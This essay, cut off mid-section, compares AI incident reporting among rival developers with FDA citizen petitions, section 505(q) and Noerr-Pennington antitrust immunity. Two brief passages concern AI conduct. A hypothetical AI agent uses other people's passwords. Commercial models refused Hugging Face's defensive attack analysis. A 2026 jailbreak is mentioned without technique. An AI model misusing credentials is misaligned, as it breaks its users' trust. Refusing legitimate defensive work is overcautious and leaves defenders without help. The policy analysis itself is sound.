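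An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. A gap in safeguards does matter more when the model is more capable. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but it can't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have used a similar trick to get something worse. The government has not published evidence that anyone did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

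Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of the order. Officials could have asked an independent laboratory to run the same prompts over a weekend. The test would have shown that other public models could produce the jailbreak's known results, but it would not have settled how far the jailbreak could go.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Anthropic had already filed to go public, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were competing with it for customers throughout.

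The order's legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences where goods might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item, and notes that Commerce had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

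A phone call to a cabinet member led to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, and no incident reporting channel was involved. A well-designed channel will not prevent misuse if companies can get faster results by bypassing it.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The first criterion would help officials notice when a report singles out one company for something many models can do.

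#### Whether a competitor was behind it

Amazon develops its own AI models, so it competes with Anthropic to some extent. But it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to add as much as $20 billion, according to GeekWire, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Amazon told Anthropic about the fault first, which would be odd if it meant to harm the company, and nobody has produced evidence that it acted in bad faith.

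Axios did not name the other five companies or describe what they told officials. Direct competitors of Anthropic may have been among them, but this will remain a suspicion unless the companies or the government disclose more.

Officials also had other reasons to act. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had upset officials by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the White House suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

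If the people familiar with Amazon are right, Jassy warned about the whole industry, but the government acted against one company. Disclosure rules for those who file reports would not have prevented that. A hostile competitor could still exploit the same situation without lying, by choosing a target that officials already distrust.

### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused competitors of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this, and it repeated the accusation to a US House committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

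Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It published totals and described its methods, but outsiders would need Anthropic's account records to check who was behind the traffic.

In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers do commonly distil models, including their own, but that would not justify using fake accounts to get around a supplier's terms, as these companies are accused of doing.

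Both American companies would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors, and Anthropic cited its findings in support of export controls on advanced chips. That stake in the outcome is a good reason to ask for the records. Anthropic also argues that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, which would be a safety problem. But the main complaint is about unfair copying. An office that handles dangerous incidents should probably send such complaints to a trade or law enforcement agency unless they describe a specific danger.

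### A watchdog's complaint and OpenAI's subpoenas

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by breaking its own published safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project argued that, given this rating, the framework required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

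OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Anyone could check the complaint against OpenAI's published documents without having to trust The Midas Project. But to settle the matter, officials would have to decide whether a company may rely on what it meant when its published text seems to say something else.

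OpenAI had already questioned The Midas Project's independence. In 2025, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to the group and several other nonprofits that had criticised it. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or directing its critics.

The question had some basis. Encode, an advocacy group that received a subpoena, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Years earlier, Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. An authority would want to know if a competitor were secretly paying for complaints.

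Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was then supporting. Calvin saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was asking legitimate questions about who was behind Encode's intervention in the lawsuit.

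Nobody has publicly shown that Musk was behind The Midas Project's complaint. Demanding documents to test such a suspicion is expensive for a small group, which must find a lawyer and search its files even if it has nothing to hide. An authority could instead ask everyone who files a report a short question about funding and competing interests, keep the answer confidential and penalise lies. The accused company would then have less excuse to investigate its critics itself.

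### Whether safety warnings serve the companies that give them

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules or influence regulators to their own advantage. Anthropic had been supporting AI regulation at the state and federal levels.

There is a sensible case for the charge. Rules require spending on lawyers and safety tests, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new competitor can. A developer that already follows a practice loses little when the law requires everyone else to follow it. Warnings can also work as advertising. When Anthropic said that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, it was also telling customers that it had an exceptionally capable product.

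But Anthropic's warnings have also done it considerable harm. Its claims about Mythos were part of the reason officials treated a small jailbreak as a national security matter, and it lost sales of its best public model for more than two weeks. The state laws it favoured also put their heaviest duties on large developers such as Anthropic, so they place little burden on startups.

Anthropic's response to the June order can support either view. The company said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and later asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. A company might say this because it sincerely wanted regulation, or because its own models had just been offline while its competitors' models stayed on the market.

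Both companies involved in the Hugging Face break-in drew lessons that suited them. OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon have similar abilities, which supports caution about products that compete with its own. Delangue said that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI, which would benefit a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face also had some evidence for its view. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

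Officials can test Hugging Face's claim by giving the same attack logs to several commercial models and seeing which ones refuse. They can't test in the same way whether open models make the world safer overall, so they have to rely more on the judgement of the person making that argument. That person's commercial interests therefore deserve more attention.

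## Drug companies' petitions against generic competitors at the FDA

For decades, drug companies have asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay competitors' products, while AI companies have only recently started reporting one another to officials. The drug companies' requests are public, so researchers have been able to establish that the FDA rejected most of them. It is much harder to tell whether the companies filed in bad faith or how long their requests kept competitors off the market.

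### How a petition works

A citizen petition is a formal request for the FDA to take an action or refrain from one. Anyone may file one, for example to ask the agency to require a new warning on a label or to reject a drug. *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"* (Feldman, 2020) traces the process to a 1970s movement to give ordinary people a say in agencies' decisions. Investors betting against a company have also filed petitions, as they did with the drug developer Cassava Sciences.

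Most of the controversy concerns petitions against generic drugs. A generic has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Its maker can rely on the brand company's clinical trials but must show that the generic is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it in a similar way. A brand company can petition the FDA to require more tests before approving the generic. Carrier and Wander (2012), in *Citizen Petitions*, found that 28% of brand companies' petitions asked for bioequivalence studies, 20% asked for other studies, and 13% challenged a drug's safety.

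The FDA has to answer every petition. Many contain detailed scientific analysis, so specialists from several fields have to read them, and lawyers have to check any legal claims. Until 2007 the agency could meet its 180-day target by replying that it had not yet decided. Aventis filed a petition in 2003 about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and waited 2,644 days for a final answer.

An open petition did not legally require the FDA to delay approving a generic. But an official who approved a drug before the agency had answered a safety objection would have had to justify that decision if the objection proved right. The brand company could therefore hope for a delay without persuading anyone that its objection was correct.

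### Why delay pays even when the petition fails

Generic competition is very expensive for a brand company. According to figures that Carrier and Wander collected, the first generic usually costs 5% to 25% less than the brand-name drug. A second brings the generic price down to about half the brand-name price, and six or more bring it down to about a quarter. The brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year.

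Sales of Vasostrict, which raises blood pressure in patients in shock, give an idea of how much a brand company can gain by delaying a generic. Its maker took in more than $780 million from it in 2020, according to Endpoints News' *FDA seeks FTC action after rejecting petition to block first generics*. That is about $2.1 million a day. If a generic took half of those sales, each day of delay would be worth a little over $1 million to the brand company, and 150 days would be worth about $160 million.

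The studies do not report what a petition costs to prepare. The FDA has estimated only the time needed for a declaration that the petitioner must sign, which it puts at 30 minutes. Suppose that lawyers and scientists charge $1 million for the whole petition. The company breaks even when

chance of delay × days of delay × daily gain = cost of the petition.

If a petition costs $1 million and each day of delay gains the brand company $1.07 million, the company breaks even when the petition has about a 0.6% chance, or one in 160, of causing a 150-day delay. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because a generic takes time to win customers and the brand company has to pay for making the extra drugs it sells. The calculation does not depend on the chance that the FDA grants the petition.

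A brand company can also keep benefiting after the delay ends. Brand companies sometimes release a slightly different version of a drug, such as a capsule instead of a tablet, and move patients to it before the generic of the old version arrives. Pharmacists can't substitute that generic for the new version, and patients who have switched seldom switch back. A delay of a few months may give the company enough time to move patients to the new version.

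Patients and insurers pay when a petition delays a generic drug. Carrier and Wander estimate that a petition by Biovail delayed a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million. They estimate that a petition by Sanofi-Aventis over the sleeping pill Ambien caused a delay of 1,225 days and cost $3.1 billion.

The incentive to delay a rival by filing is probably weaker in AI. A brand company is often the only seller of its drug, so it keeps the entire benefit of delaying a generic. If Ostrey held up Larkfield's agent, some of Larkfield's customers would go to other developers, while Ostrey alone would bear the cost and risk of filing. But filing could cost Ostrey much less than a petition costs a drug company, because the US state laws on AI incidents do not require evidence with a report.

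### How often the FDA turned petitions down

Carrier and Wander searched the government's public database for every petition filed with the FDA from 2001 to 2010 about a current or pending drug. They found 258. Brand companies filed 68% of them, generic companies 22%, and universities, doctors, hospitals and others 10%. Of the brand companies' petitions, 78% were aimed at generics.

The FDA granted 19% of the petitions and denied 81%. These percentages cover 161 petitions. Carrier and Wander excluded 81 others for which they could not find an answer, and 16 on which the FDA's ruling was truly mixed. Those 16 were among 51 rulings that granted one part of a petition and denied another. Working separately, Carrier and Wander read each of the 51 to see what it changed in practice, and they agreed on 47. They classed 12 as grants, 23 as denials and the other 16 as mixed. Without this sorting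 the grant rate was 15%, so the sorting did not make the petitioners look worse.

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, studied a narrower group, the 505(q) petitions filed from 2011 to 2015. These petitions could delay a pending application for a generic or similar drug, and section 505(q) of the drug statute has governed them since 2007. Brand companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92% of the whole group.

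Carrier and Minniti also found that companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of the date a patent or other exclusive right expired, which is often when a generic can first go on sale. The FDA denied 98% of these late petitions. The average petition more than doubled in length over the five years, and the FDA granted only 3% of those that were longer than average.

Feldman and several colleagues had also collected 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic. In some years these made up as many as one in five citizen petitions to the FDA on any subject, including food and tobacco. According to Feldman, companies often filed them in the months before they expected the FDA to approve the generic. The FDA took about four years on average to approve the generics these petitions concerned, so a company that had known about an application from the start would have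 had plenty of time to object earlier.

The FDA's own totals look less extreme. By September 2023, it had resolved 265 petitions under section 505(q), according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. It had denied 189 (71%) and granted 10 in full and 58 in part. Petitioners had withdrawn the other eight.

Much of the gap between 71% and 92% comes from how researchers count partial grants. In fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the period closest to the one Carrier and Minniti studied, the FDA denied 72 of 105 petitions outright and gave mixed rulings on 26. Carrier and Minniti probably got 92% by treating most of the mixed rulings as denials, as Carrier and Wander had often done. There is good reason to do this, because the FDA sometimes "grants" a request to do what it was going to do anyway. Ortho-McNeil, for example, asked it to require tests of generic versions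 of the bladder drug Ditropan XL both with and without food. FDA guidance already called for those tests, so granting that part of the petition changed nothing, but the agency took more than 14 months to reply.

### Why a denial does not prove bad faith

Denial is not a reliable sign of bad faith, because petitioners with little or nothing to gain also failed. Carrier and Wander found that the FDA had granted none of the petitions from universities, hospitals and others outside the drug companies, though this group was small and included law firms acting for clients they did not name. Generic companies' petitions failed 72% of the time, not much less often than the 80% failure rate for brand companies' petitions against generics.

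The FDA may also deny a petition without deciding whether it is right. If a petition objects to one detail of a generic that is still under review, the agency will normally refuse to comment on that detail until it has decided on the whole application. This protects the generic company, which has a right to a hearing if the FDA turns its application down. The agency counts these refusals to comment as denials of the petition.

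A petitioner can be right about a danger that the FDA already knows about. Purdue Pharma and Endo Pharmaceuticals petitioned the agency to require more studies or warnings for certain opioid painkillers. The FDA was already requiring manufacturers of slow-release opioids to test how alcohol affected the release of the drug. It granted the petitions where they asked for steps it had taken or was taking, and denied the rest. The petitions added work, although the danger was real.

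Late filing is better evidence of a wish to delay, though it can also have innocent explanations. The FDA does not normally disclose that a company has applied to sell a generic. The brand company may find out only when the applicant announces the application or challenges a patent, and it may not learn how the generic differs from its own drug until later, for example at a patent trial. An authority can distinguish deliberate delay from innocent lateness by asking when the petitioner learned the facts.

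Carrier and Minniti found that the FDA granted none of the petitions that it decided on the same day as it approved the generic. This is weak evidence of the companies' motives, because the result was close to inevitable. The agency would rarely agree that a generic needed more tests and approve it without them on the same day.

The denial rates show that these petitions seldom told the FDA anything new. Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drugs office, told a Senate committee in 2006 that petitions very rarely raised issues his staff had not fully considered. This matters when designing a reporting channel, whatever the petitioners' motives, because officials have to read the useless reports along with the useful ones. But this record does not justify dismissing the next report because a competitor sent it.

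#### A petition with a sound point

Salix Pharmaceuticals sold Colazal, a treatment for ulcerative colitis, and stood to lose sales to generics. It filed petitions asking the FDA to require additional tests before approving any generic version, and to publish guidance on how companies should prove bioequivalence. The FDA rejected many of the tests as unnecessary and declined to write the guidance.

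But the FDA agreed with Salix on one matter. Because the instructions on Colazal's label had changed, generic companies needed to do some of the tests Salix had asked for, including another study of the drug taken with and without food. The new requirement applied to Roxane Laboratories, whose version became the first generic of Colazal the FDA approved.

Salix argued that the existing tests could not establish that a generic would work the same way, which the FDA considers a possible public health issue. It had not shown that a generic had hurt anyone. Carrier and Wander, who are very critical of brand companies' petitions, classed the ruling as a grant because it changed what applicants had to do.

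The FDA compared each test with the new label, accepted the necessary ones and refused the others. It did not need to know why Salix had filed. An authority could handle Ostrey's report the same way, by confirming that Larkfield's agent uses other people's passwords and ignoring any demand that doesn't follow from that fact.

### Section 505(q), Congress's remedy of 2007

After the Senate committee's hearing in 2006, Congress added section 505(q) to the drug statute. The section took effect on 27 September 2007 and covers petitions that could delay a generic or another drug whose application relies partly on earlier research. Since 2012 it has also covered petitions about biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made from living cells.

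#### The rule against delay

The FDA may not delay approval of a generic because of a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA's *Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)* (2019) explains how the agency applies this rule. Officials first ask whether the generic would be ready for approval "but for" the issues in the petition. If other problems would hold the generic up anyway, the petition is not causing a delay.

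If the petition is the only obstacle, officials delay approval of the generic when approving it could harm the public if the petitioner turned out to be right. They make a preliminary evaluation of the objection before deciding, but a plausible objection about a serious matter could still delay approval and later prove false. The test therefore reduces the opportunity for misuse without removing it. An authority that can suspend an AI model would face the same difficulty, because accusations about AI often concern very serious harm.

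When the FDA decides to delay a generic drug because of a petition, it must tell the generic company within 30 days and summarise the issues so that the company can respond. It does not tell the petitioner, so a brand company doesn't learn from the agency that its petition is working. The US state laws on AI incidents do not require officials to tell a developer about an accusation.

#### The deadline

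The 2007 law required the FDA to give a final answer to a petition within 180 days, and Congress shortened this to 150 days in 2012. The FDA cannot extend the deadline for any reason, even if the petitioner consents or the agency has decided that public health requires a delay in approving the generic.

The law also requires courts to dismiss a case if a company sues the FDA over issues in its petition before the agency has answered or the deadline for answering has passed. The company can sue again afterwards.

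#### The certification

The FDA will not review a 505(q) petition unless the petitioner signs a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the petition includes everything it relies on and representative information unfavourable to it. The petitioner must also name anyone paying for the petition and give the date the information first became known. People who submit comments or extra material sign a similar statement and also declare that they did not deliberately hold the material back.

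The FDA requires the declaration to match the statute word for word, and a date without a day, such as "May 2010", is not valid. A petitioner cannot fix a faulty declaration by sending a correction and has to withdraw the petition and file it again. The deadline for an answer then starts from the new filing.

Such strictness suits companies with lawyers, but a member of the public who had seen an AI agent misbehave could easily fail to comply. An AI authority could ask corporate reporters for the same information and accept it in any wording. The date would be especially useful because if Ostrey delayed reporting a fault until just before Larkfield's launch, it would have to admit the delay or lie about it.

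#### The power to deny a petition filed for delay

The FDA may deny a petition at any point if the petitioner filed it mainly to delay an approval and the petition does not "on its face raise valid scientific or regulatory issues". Because both conditions must hold, a company that obviously wants to delay an approval can still get a full review by raising a plausible issue.

These conditions protect valid objections raised by self-interested companies, but they made the FDA's power to reject petitions nearly useless. The FDA told Congress that the conditions were "extremely difficult to meet", as Carrier recounts in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. Officials can't tell a company's main purpose from a petition about safety. They also hesitate to call an objection invalid after a quick look, since a mistake could hurt patients years later. When RAPS's *FDA Cracking Down on Attempts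 to Delay Entry* appeared, the agency had never rejected a petition on these grounds.

Carrier would remove both conditions and look at how promptly the petitioner filed. Timing is much easier to establish than purpose. But a rule based on timing alone could lead the FDA to discard a true warning because it came late, even though the delay doesn't make the danger smaller. Late filing would be a better reason to question or penalise the petitioner than to leave the objection unread.

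### The FDA's 2019 guidance

In September 2019 the FDA listed signs that a petitioner's main aim is delay. They include:

- waiting an unreasonable time after learning the facts
- filing close to the first date on which the FDA could approve the generic
- filing one petition after another about issues that the company could have raised together
- giving little or no data
- repeating an objection that the FDA has already answered
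- staying silent when the FDA asked for public comment on the same question
- asking for stricter standards for the competitor than the petitioner's own product has to meet

The list isn't complete, and no single sign is necessarily decisive. The FDA also considers whether the company has filed petitions to cause delay before. Officials can check most of these signs from dates and documents, without guessing anyone's motives. The last sign on the list would apply to Ostrey, whose own agent has the same fault as Larkfield's.

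If the FDA concludes that a petition's main purpose was to delay a generic competitor, it may say so in its response. It also intends to refer such cases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate unfair competition, and to mention them in its annual report to Congress. Antitrust law broadly protects companies that petition the government, so a referral does not guarantee a penalty.

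The guidance also narrowed which petitions the FDA handles under section 505(q). The agency now includes a petition only if the FDA is due to finish reviewing a related application before the 150 days run out. If the review will take longer, the FDA considers the petition without that deadline. This saves specialists from studying a petition against a generic that may be far from approval, but it makes the numbers from before and after the change hard to compare.

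### Par's petition against Eagle's generic

Par Sterile Products sells Vasostrict. On 8 November 2021 it asked the FDA not to approve a generic version by Eagle Pharmaceuticals, or any other generic version, unless the maker showed that the product's acidity would stay within the approved limits until its expiry date. Par argued that the pH of Eagle's product was likely to drift upwards over time, and that this could make the drug less stable or provoke an immune reaction in patients. (A higher pH means lower acidity.)

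Par had already raised the drift at a patent trial against Eagle in July 2021. The court rejected the argument and found that Eagle's product did not infringe Par's patents. It entered final judgment on 16 September, according to a letter from the FDA to Eagle. Par's lawyers had written privately to the FDA on 10 September. The agency replied on 27 October that a private letter was the wrong way to raise such concerns, because other people could not respond to it. Par filed its petition 12 days later.

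The FDA rejected the petition on 15 December and approved Eagle's generic the same day. Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition* reports that the agency faulted Par for giving no evidence that the pH would drift, for relying on the parties' proposed findings of fact without addressing the court's actual findings, and for leaving out trial exhibits that the petition mentioned. The FDA wrote that Par appeared to have filed mainly for delay and had failed to raise valid issues, and it referred the case to the FTC.

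Par's lawyer, Chad Landmon, denied that Par wanted to cause delay. In a letter sent before the decision, Landmon argued that the scientific question was still open because the court had not seen data on batches released at the upper end of Eagle's permitted pH range. The petition had cited the court's ruling, and the relevant facts had become public only at the trial. Landmon also pointed out that Par had first tried a private letter, which the FDA would not have had to answer before approving the generic. This is a fair argument, since a company interested only in delay would have had less reason to start with a private letter.

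Most of the FDA's objections did not depend on Par's motives. Anyone could compare the petition with the court's ruling and see what Par had left out. These omissions mattered more because section 505(q) requires petitioners to include unfavourable information. A simple request for data would have exposed the petition's weakness even if Par had been sincere.

The petition does not seem to have delayed Eagle's approval, although the FDA believed it was filed for that purpose. In June 2021, Eagle announced that the FDA aimed to finish its review by 15 December (Wonder, 2021, *Eagle Pharmaceuticals announces FDA maintains prioritisation of ANDA for vasopressin*), and the agency approved the drug on that date. Eagle planned to start shipping on 17 January 2022, according to Citeline's *Eagle Bags Vasopressin Exclusivity And Details Launch Plans*. Specialists still had to spend part of those 37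 days answering the petition.

Kurt Karst, a lawyer who follows these petitions, told Pink Sheet that it was the first such finding he had seen. The FDA had held the power for 14 years.

### How much delay petitions caused

#### Feldman's four petitions

Feldman tried to work out what late petitions had cost. From the collection of 249 petitions, Feldman selected those that a drug company had filed within six months of the generic's approval and that the FDA had denied. Feldman included only cases in which the FDA approved the generic within one business day of the denial and the generic went on sale within a week of approval. Feldman reasoned that the petition was probably the last obstacle in these cases.

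Four petitions with adequate price and sales data remained, two from 2008 and two from 2012. They concerned the blood pressure drugs Plendil and Altace, the antipsychotic Seroquel (which doctors also prescribe for depression) and the muscle relaxant Zanaflex. By Feldman's count, they delayed generics by 139, 33, 200 and 149 days, a total of 521 days.

For each drug, Feldman multiplied the amount sold during the delay by the share of the market that generics later took and by the price difference between the brand-name drug and the generic. The sales data covered just under a million Medicare patients, so Feldman scaled the result up to the US population. The extra spending came to $1.9 billion, or $3.6 million a day. Government insurance programmes paid about $782 million of it.

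Feldman calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out petitions that worked together with other delaying tactics. But the estimate is generous in another respect, because it counts every day from the petition's filing to the generic's approval as delay. This assumes that the FDA would otherwise have approved the generic on the day the petition arrived, which is unlikely for most drugs.

Seroquel does not meet Feldman's own conditions. The FDA denied the Seroquel petition on 7 March 2012 and approved the generic 20 days later, so something other than the open petition probably held up the approval at the end. Seroquel contributed more to the total cost than any of the other three drugs. Without it, the count would fall to 321 days and the cost would be much lower.

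#### The FDA's count

The FDA must tell Congress each year how many drug approvals 505(q) petitions have delayed. It reported only ten from 2008 to 2015, according to *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016) reports that three petitions caused two of these delays in fiscal 2015. The FDA approved 538 applications of the relevant kinds that year.

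The FDA then reported one delay of 28 days for 2016. It first reported the same delay for 2017 too, but has since corrected the mistake in its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, and the figure for 2017 is zero. It also found no delays from 2020 through 2023. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from its *Fourteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* and *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

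| Fiscal year | 505(q) petitions received | Applications delayed, by the FDA's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 | 2 |
| 2009 | 31 | 1 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| 2015 | 15 | 2 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |

Critics usually imply far more delay than this, but the FDA's definition keeps its numbers low. In its report for 2014, the agency said that a petition does not delay a generic if the agency answers it within the legal deadline. By that rule, none of Feldman's four petitions caused a delay, because the FDA answered all of them within the 180 days then allowed, although it answered the one about Seroquel on the last day. The FDA would not count a generic as delayed if it was ready in the first month and had to wait until the fifth.

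Carrier points out that this is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own "but for" test, which depends on when the generic would have been ready without the petition. The FDA does not publish that date or identify the petitions it counts as causing delay, so outsiders can't correct its figures.

Decisions on the same day also don't show whether a petition delayed a generic. When the FDA denies a petition and approves the generic together, it may have held the approval until it finished reviewing the petition, or it may have finished weeks earlier and held the denial, in which case the petition had no effect on the generic. Feldman's method can't distinguish between these two cases. Carrier suggests the agency might hold a denial to avoid a lawsuit, since the brand company has less reason to sue once the generic is about to go on sale.

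The true delay probably lies somewhere in the wide gap between the FDA's count and what the critics suggest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a bill against abusive petitions would save the government $117 million over ten years. Feldman calculated that just four petitions had cost government programmes more than six times that amount. The first figure is a forecast for a single bill and the second is a past loss, but both depend heavily on how many days of delay the petitions caused.

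Carrier wants Congress to make the FDA publish every 505(q) petition, along with the staff time it took, any delay it caused, and how that delay was calculated. An AI authority could avoid the same dispute by recording, when a report arrives, what the authority already planned to do about the model and when. Officials could then compare those plans with what happened.

### Which parts of the remedy worked

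The deadline worked best. In each fiscal year from 2021 to 2023, the FDA missed it for only one of the petitions that came due. A company may still gain a few months under this process, but waits of several years, like those over Lovenox and Ambien, should no longer happen.

Congress may not have intended it, but the deadline makes the FDA put 505(q) petitions ahead of other work, including petitions from people with safety concerns about drugs already in use. The FDA told Congress that it met the deadlines partly by moving staff from other tasks. Brand companies file most 505(q) petitions, so the law gave their complaints priority. The US state laws on AI incidents could have a similar effect, because they give frontier developers' reports priority over the public's.

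The rule against unnecessary delay may also have worked, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the FDA's own count. The agency approved Eagle's drug on the planned date despite Par's petition, which is a good sign, though one case can't show what usually happens.

The law's certification requirement did not discourage petitions at first. Carrier and Wander found that brand companies' petitions against generics rose from about nine a year in the three years before the change to about 16 a year in the three years after it, counting only petitions for which they could find a ruling. Many patents on successful drugs were about to expire, which may explain part of the increase. Nobody has measured whether the certification made petitions more honest.

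The number of petitions the FDA resolved fell later, from 21 in fiscal 2018 to eight in 2019 and three in 2023. The agency suggests that the 2019 guidance may have contributed, and companies may have become more careful once the FDA threatened to refer them to the FTC. But the narrower definition would have reduced the numbers even if companies had kept filing as before. The totals leave out the petitions that definition excludes, so they can't show how much of the fall came from companies filing fewer petitions.

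The FDA's power to deny petitions filed for delay has had little direct effect. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the agency concluded only once, in Par's case, that a company had filed a petition mainly for delay. By then the FTC had sued one company, ViroPharma, over its petitions, and a court had dismissed the case.

In July 2026, the FDA's list of annual reports still ended with fiscal 2023, so there was no official count of petitions or delays for 2024 or 2025.

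A Senate bill, the Stop STALLING Act, would go further by letting the FTC sue companies that file objectively baseless petitions to delay generics or biosimilars. PolicySoup's *S. 1095 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that the penalties would depend on the company's revenue or the number of days involved. Senators introduced the bill on 24 March 2025, according to the official record at GovInfo (2025), and the Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate. It was still on the Senate's calendar in June 2026.

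Penalties on that scale might deter a brand company that gains $1 million a day from an open petition, because it could lose the same amount or more. Such a company has little reason to fear a public rebuke. A company like Salix, which was partly right, would be protected because the penalties would apply only to objectively baseless petitions.

The bill would also make the FTC's case easier to prove when the health department, which includes the FDA, refers a petition as an attempt at delay. A court would then presume that the petition was part of a series of shams unless the company showed otherwise. This would help only if the FDA made such referrals more often than it has so far.

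## When a complaint to government loses its antitrust immunity

When the FDA refers a drug company's petition to the FTC, the FTC has to overcome Noerr-Pennington immunity. Under this rule, asking the government to act usually does not violate US antitrust law, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor. The main exception is a sham request, which is only a cover for harming the competitor through the process itself.

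Without this immunity, companies could use antitrust law to punish competitors for reporting them. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and it forbids monopolising a market or trying to. A company that wins a private suit can recover three times its losses, plus its lawyers' fees. If Larkfield could bring such a suit over any report that Ostrey filed for selfish reasons, Ostrey's lawyers would probably advise it not to report even real dangers.

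### Lobbying that aims to hurt a competitor

Half of the rule's name comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Twenty-four railroads, which competed with truckers for long-distance freight, had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws against heavy trucks. The firm wrote much of the material itself and made it look like the spontaneous opinion of citizens and civic groups. The railroads also persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors.

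The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. It accepted the judge's finding about their motive but held that it didn't matter. The Court reasoned that elected officials can't represent people who aren't free to tell them what they want, and that punishing lobbying under the Sherman Act would raise serious questions about the constitutional right to petition. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the opinion, added that people who hope to gain from a decision probably supply "much of the information upon which governments must act", so disqualifying them would leave officials knowing less.

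The railroads had hidden behind other groups, as the truckers had, but this made no difference either. The Court called the disguise unethical but said that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics. The trial judge had not identified any particular false statement, but found that the railroads repeated "a dramatic fragment of truth" until it misled people. Ostrey does something similar when it reports Larkfield's fault and leaves out its own. Antitrust law would probably not punish Ostrey for paying a nonprofit to file the report.

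The other half of the name comes from *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The miners' union and several large coal companies persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. They also urged the Authority to buy less coal through short-term deals, most of which the wage rule did not cover. A small coal company said the aim was to drive small producers out of business.

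The Court held that companies may join together to influence officials even if they intend to eliminate competition, and even if the lobbying is part of a larger illegal scheme. The rest of the scheme is not protected, so the union could still be liable if it had agreed with the large companies to impose wages on the small ones. A trial judge could also let the jury hear about the lobbying as evidence of the private agreement's purpose.

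### Harming a competitor through the process

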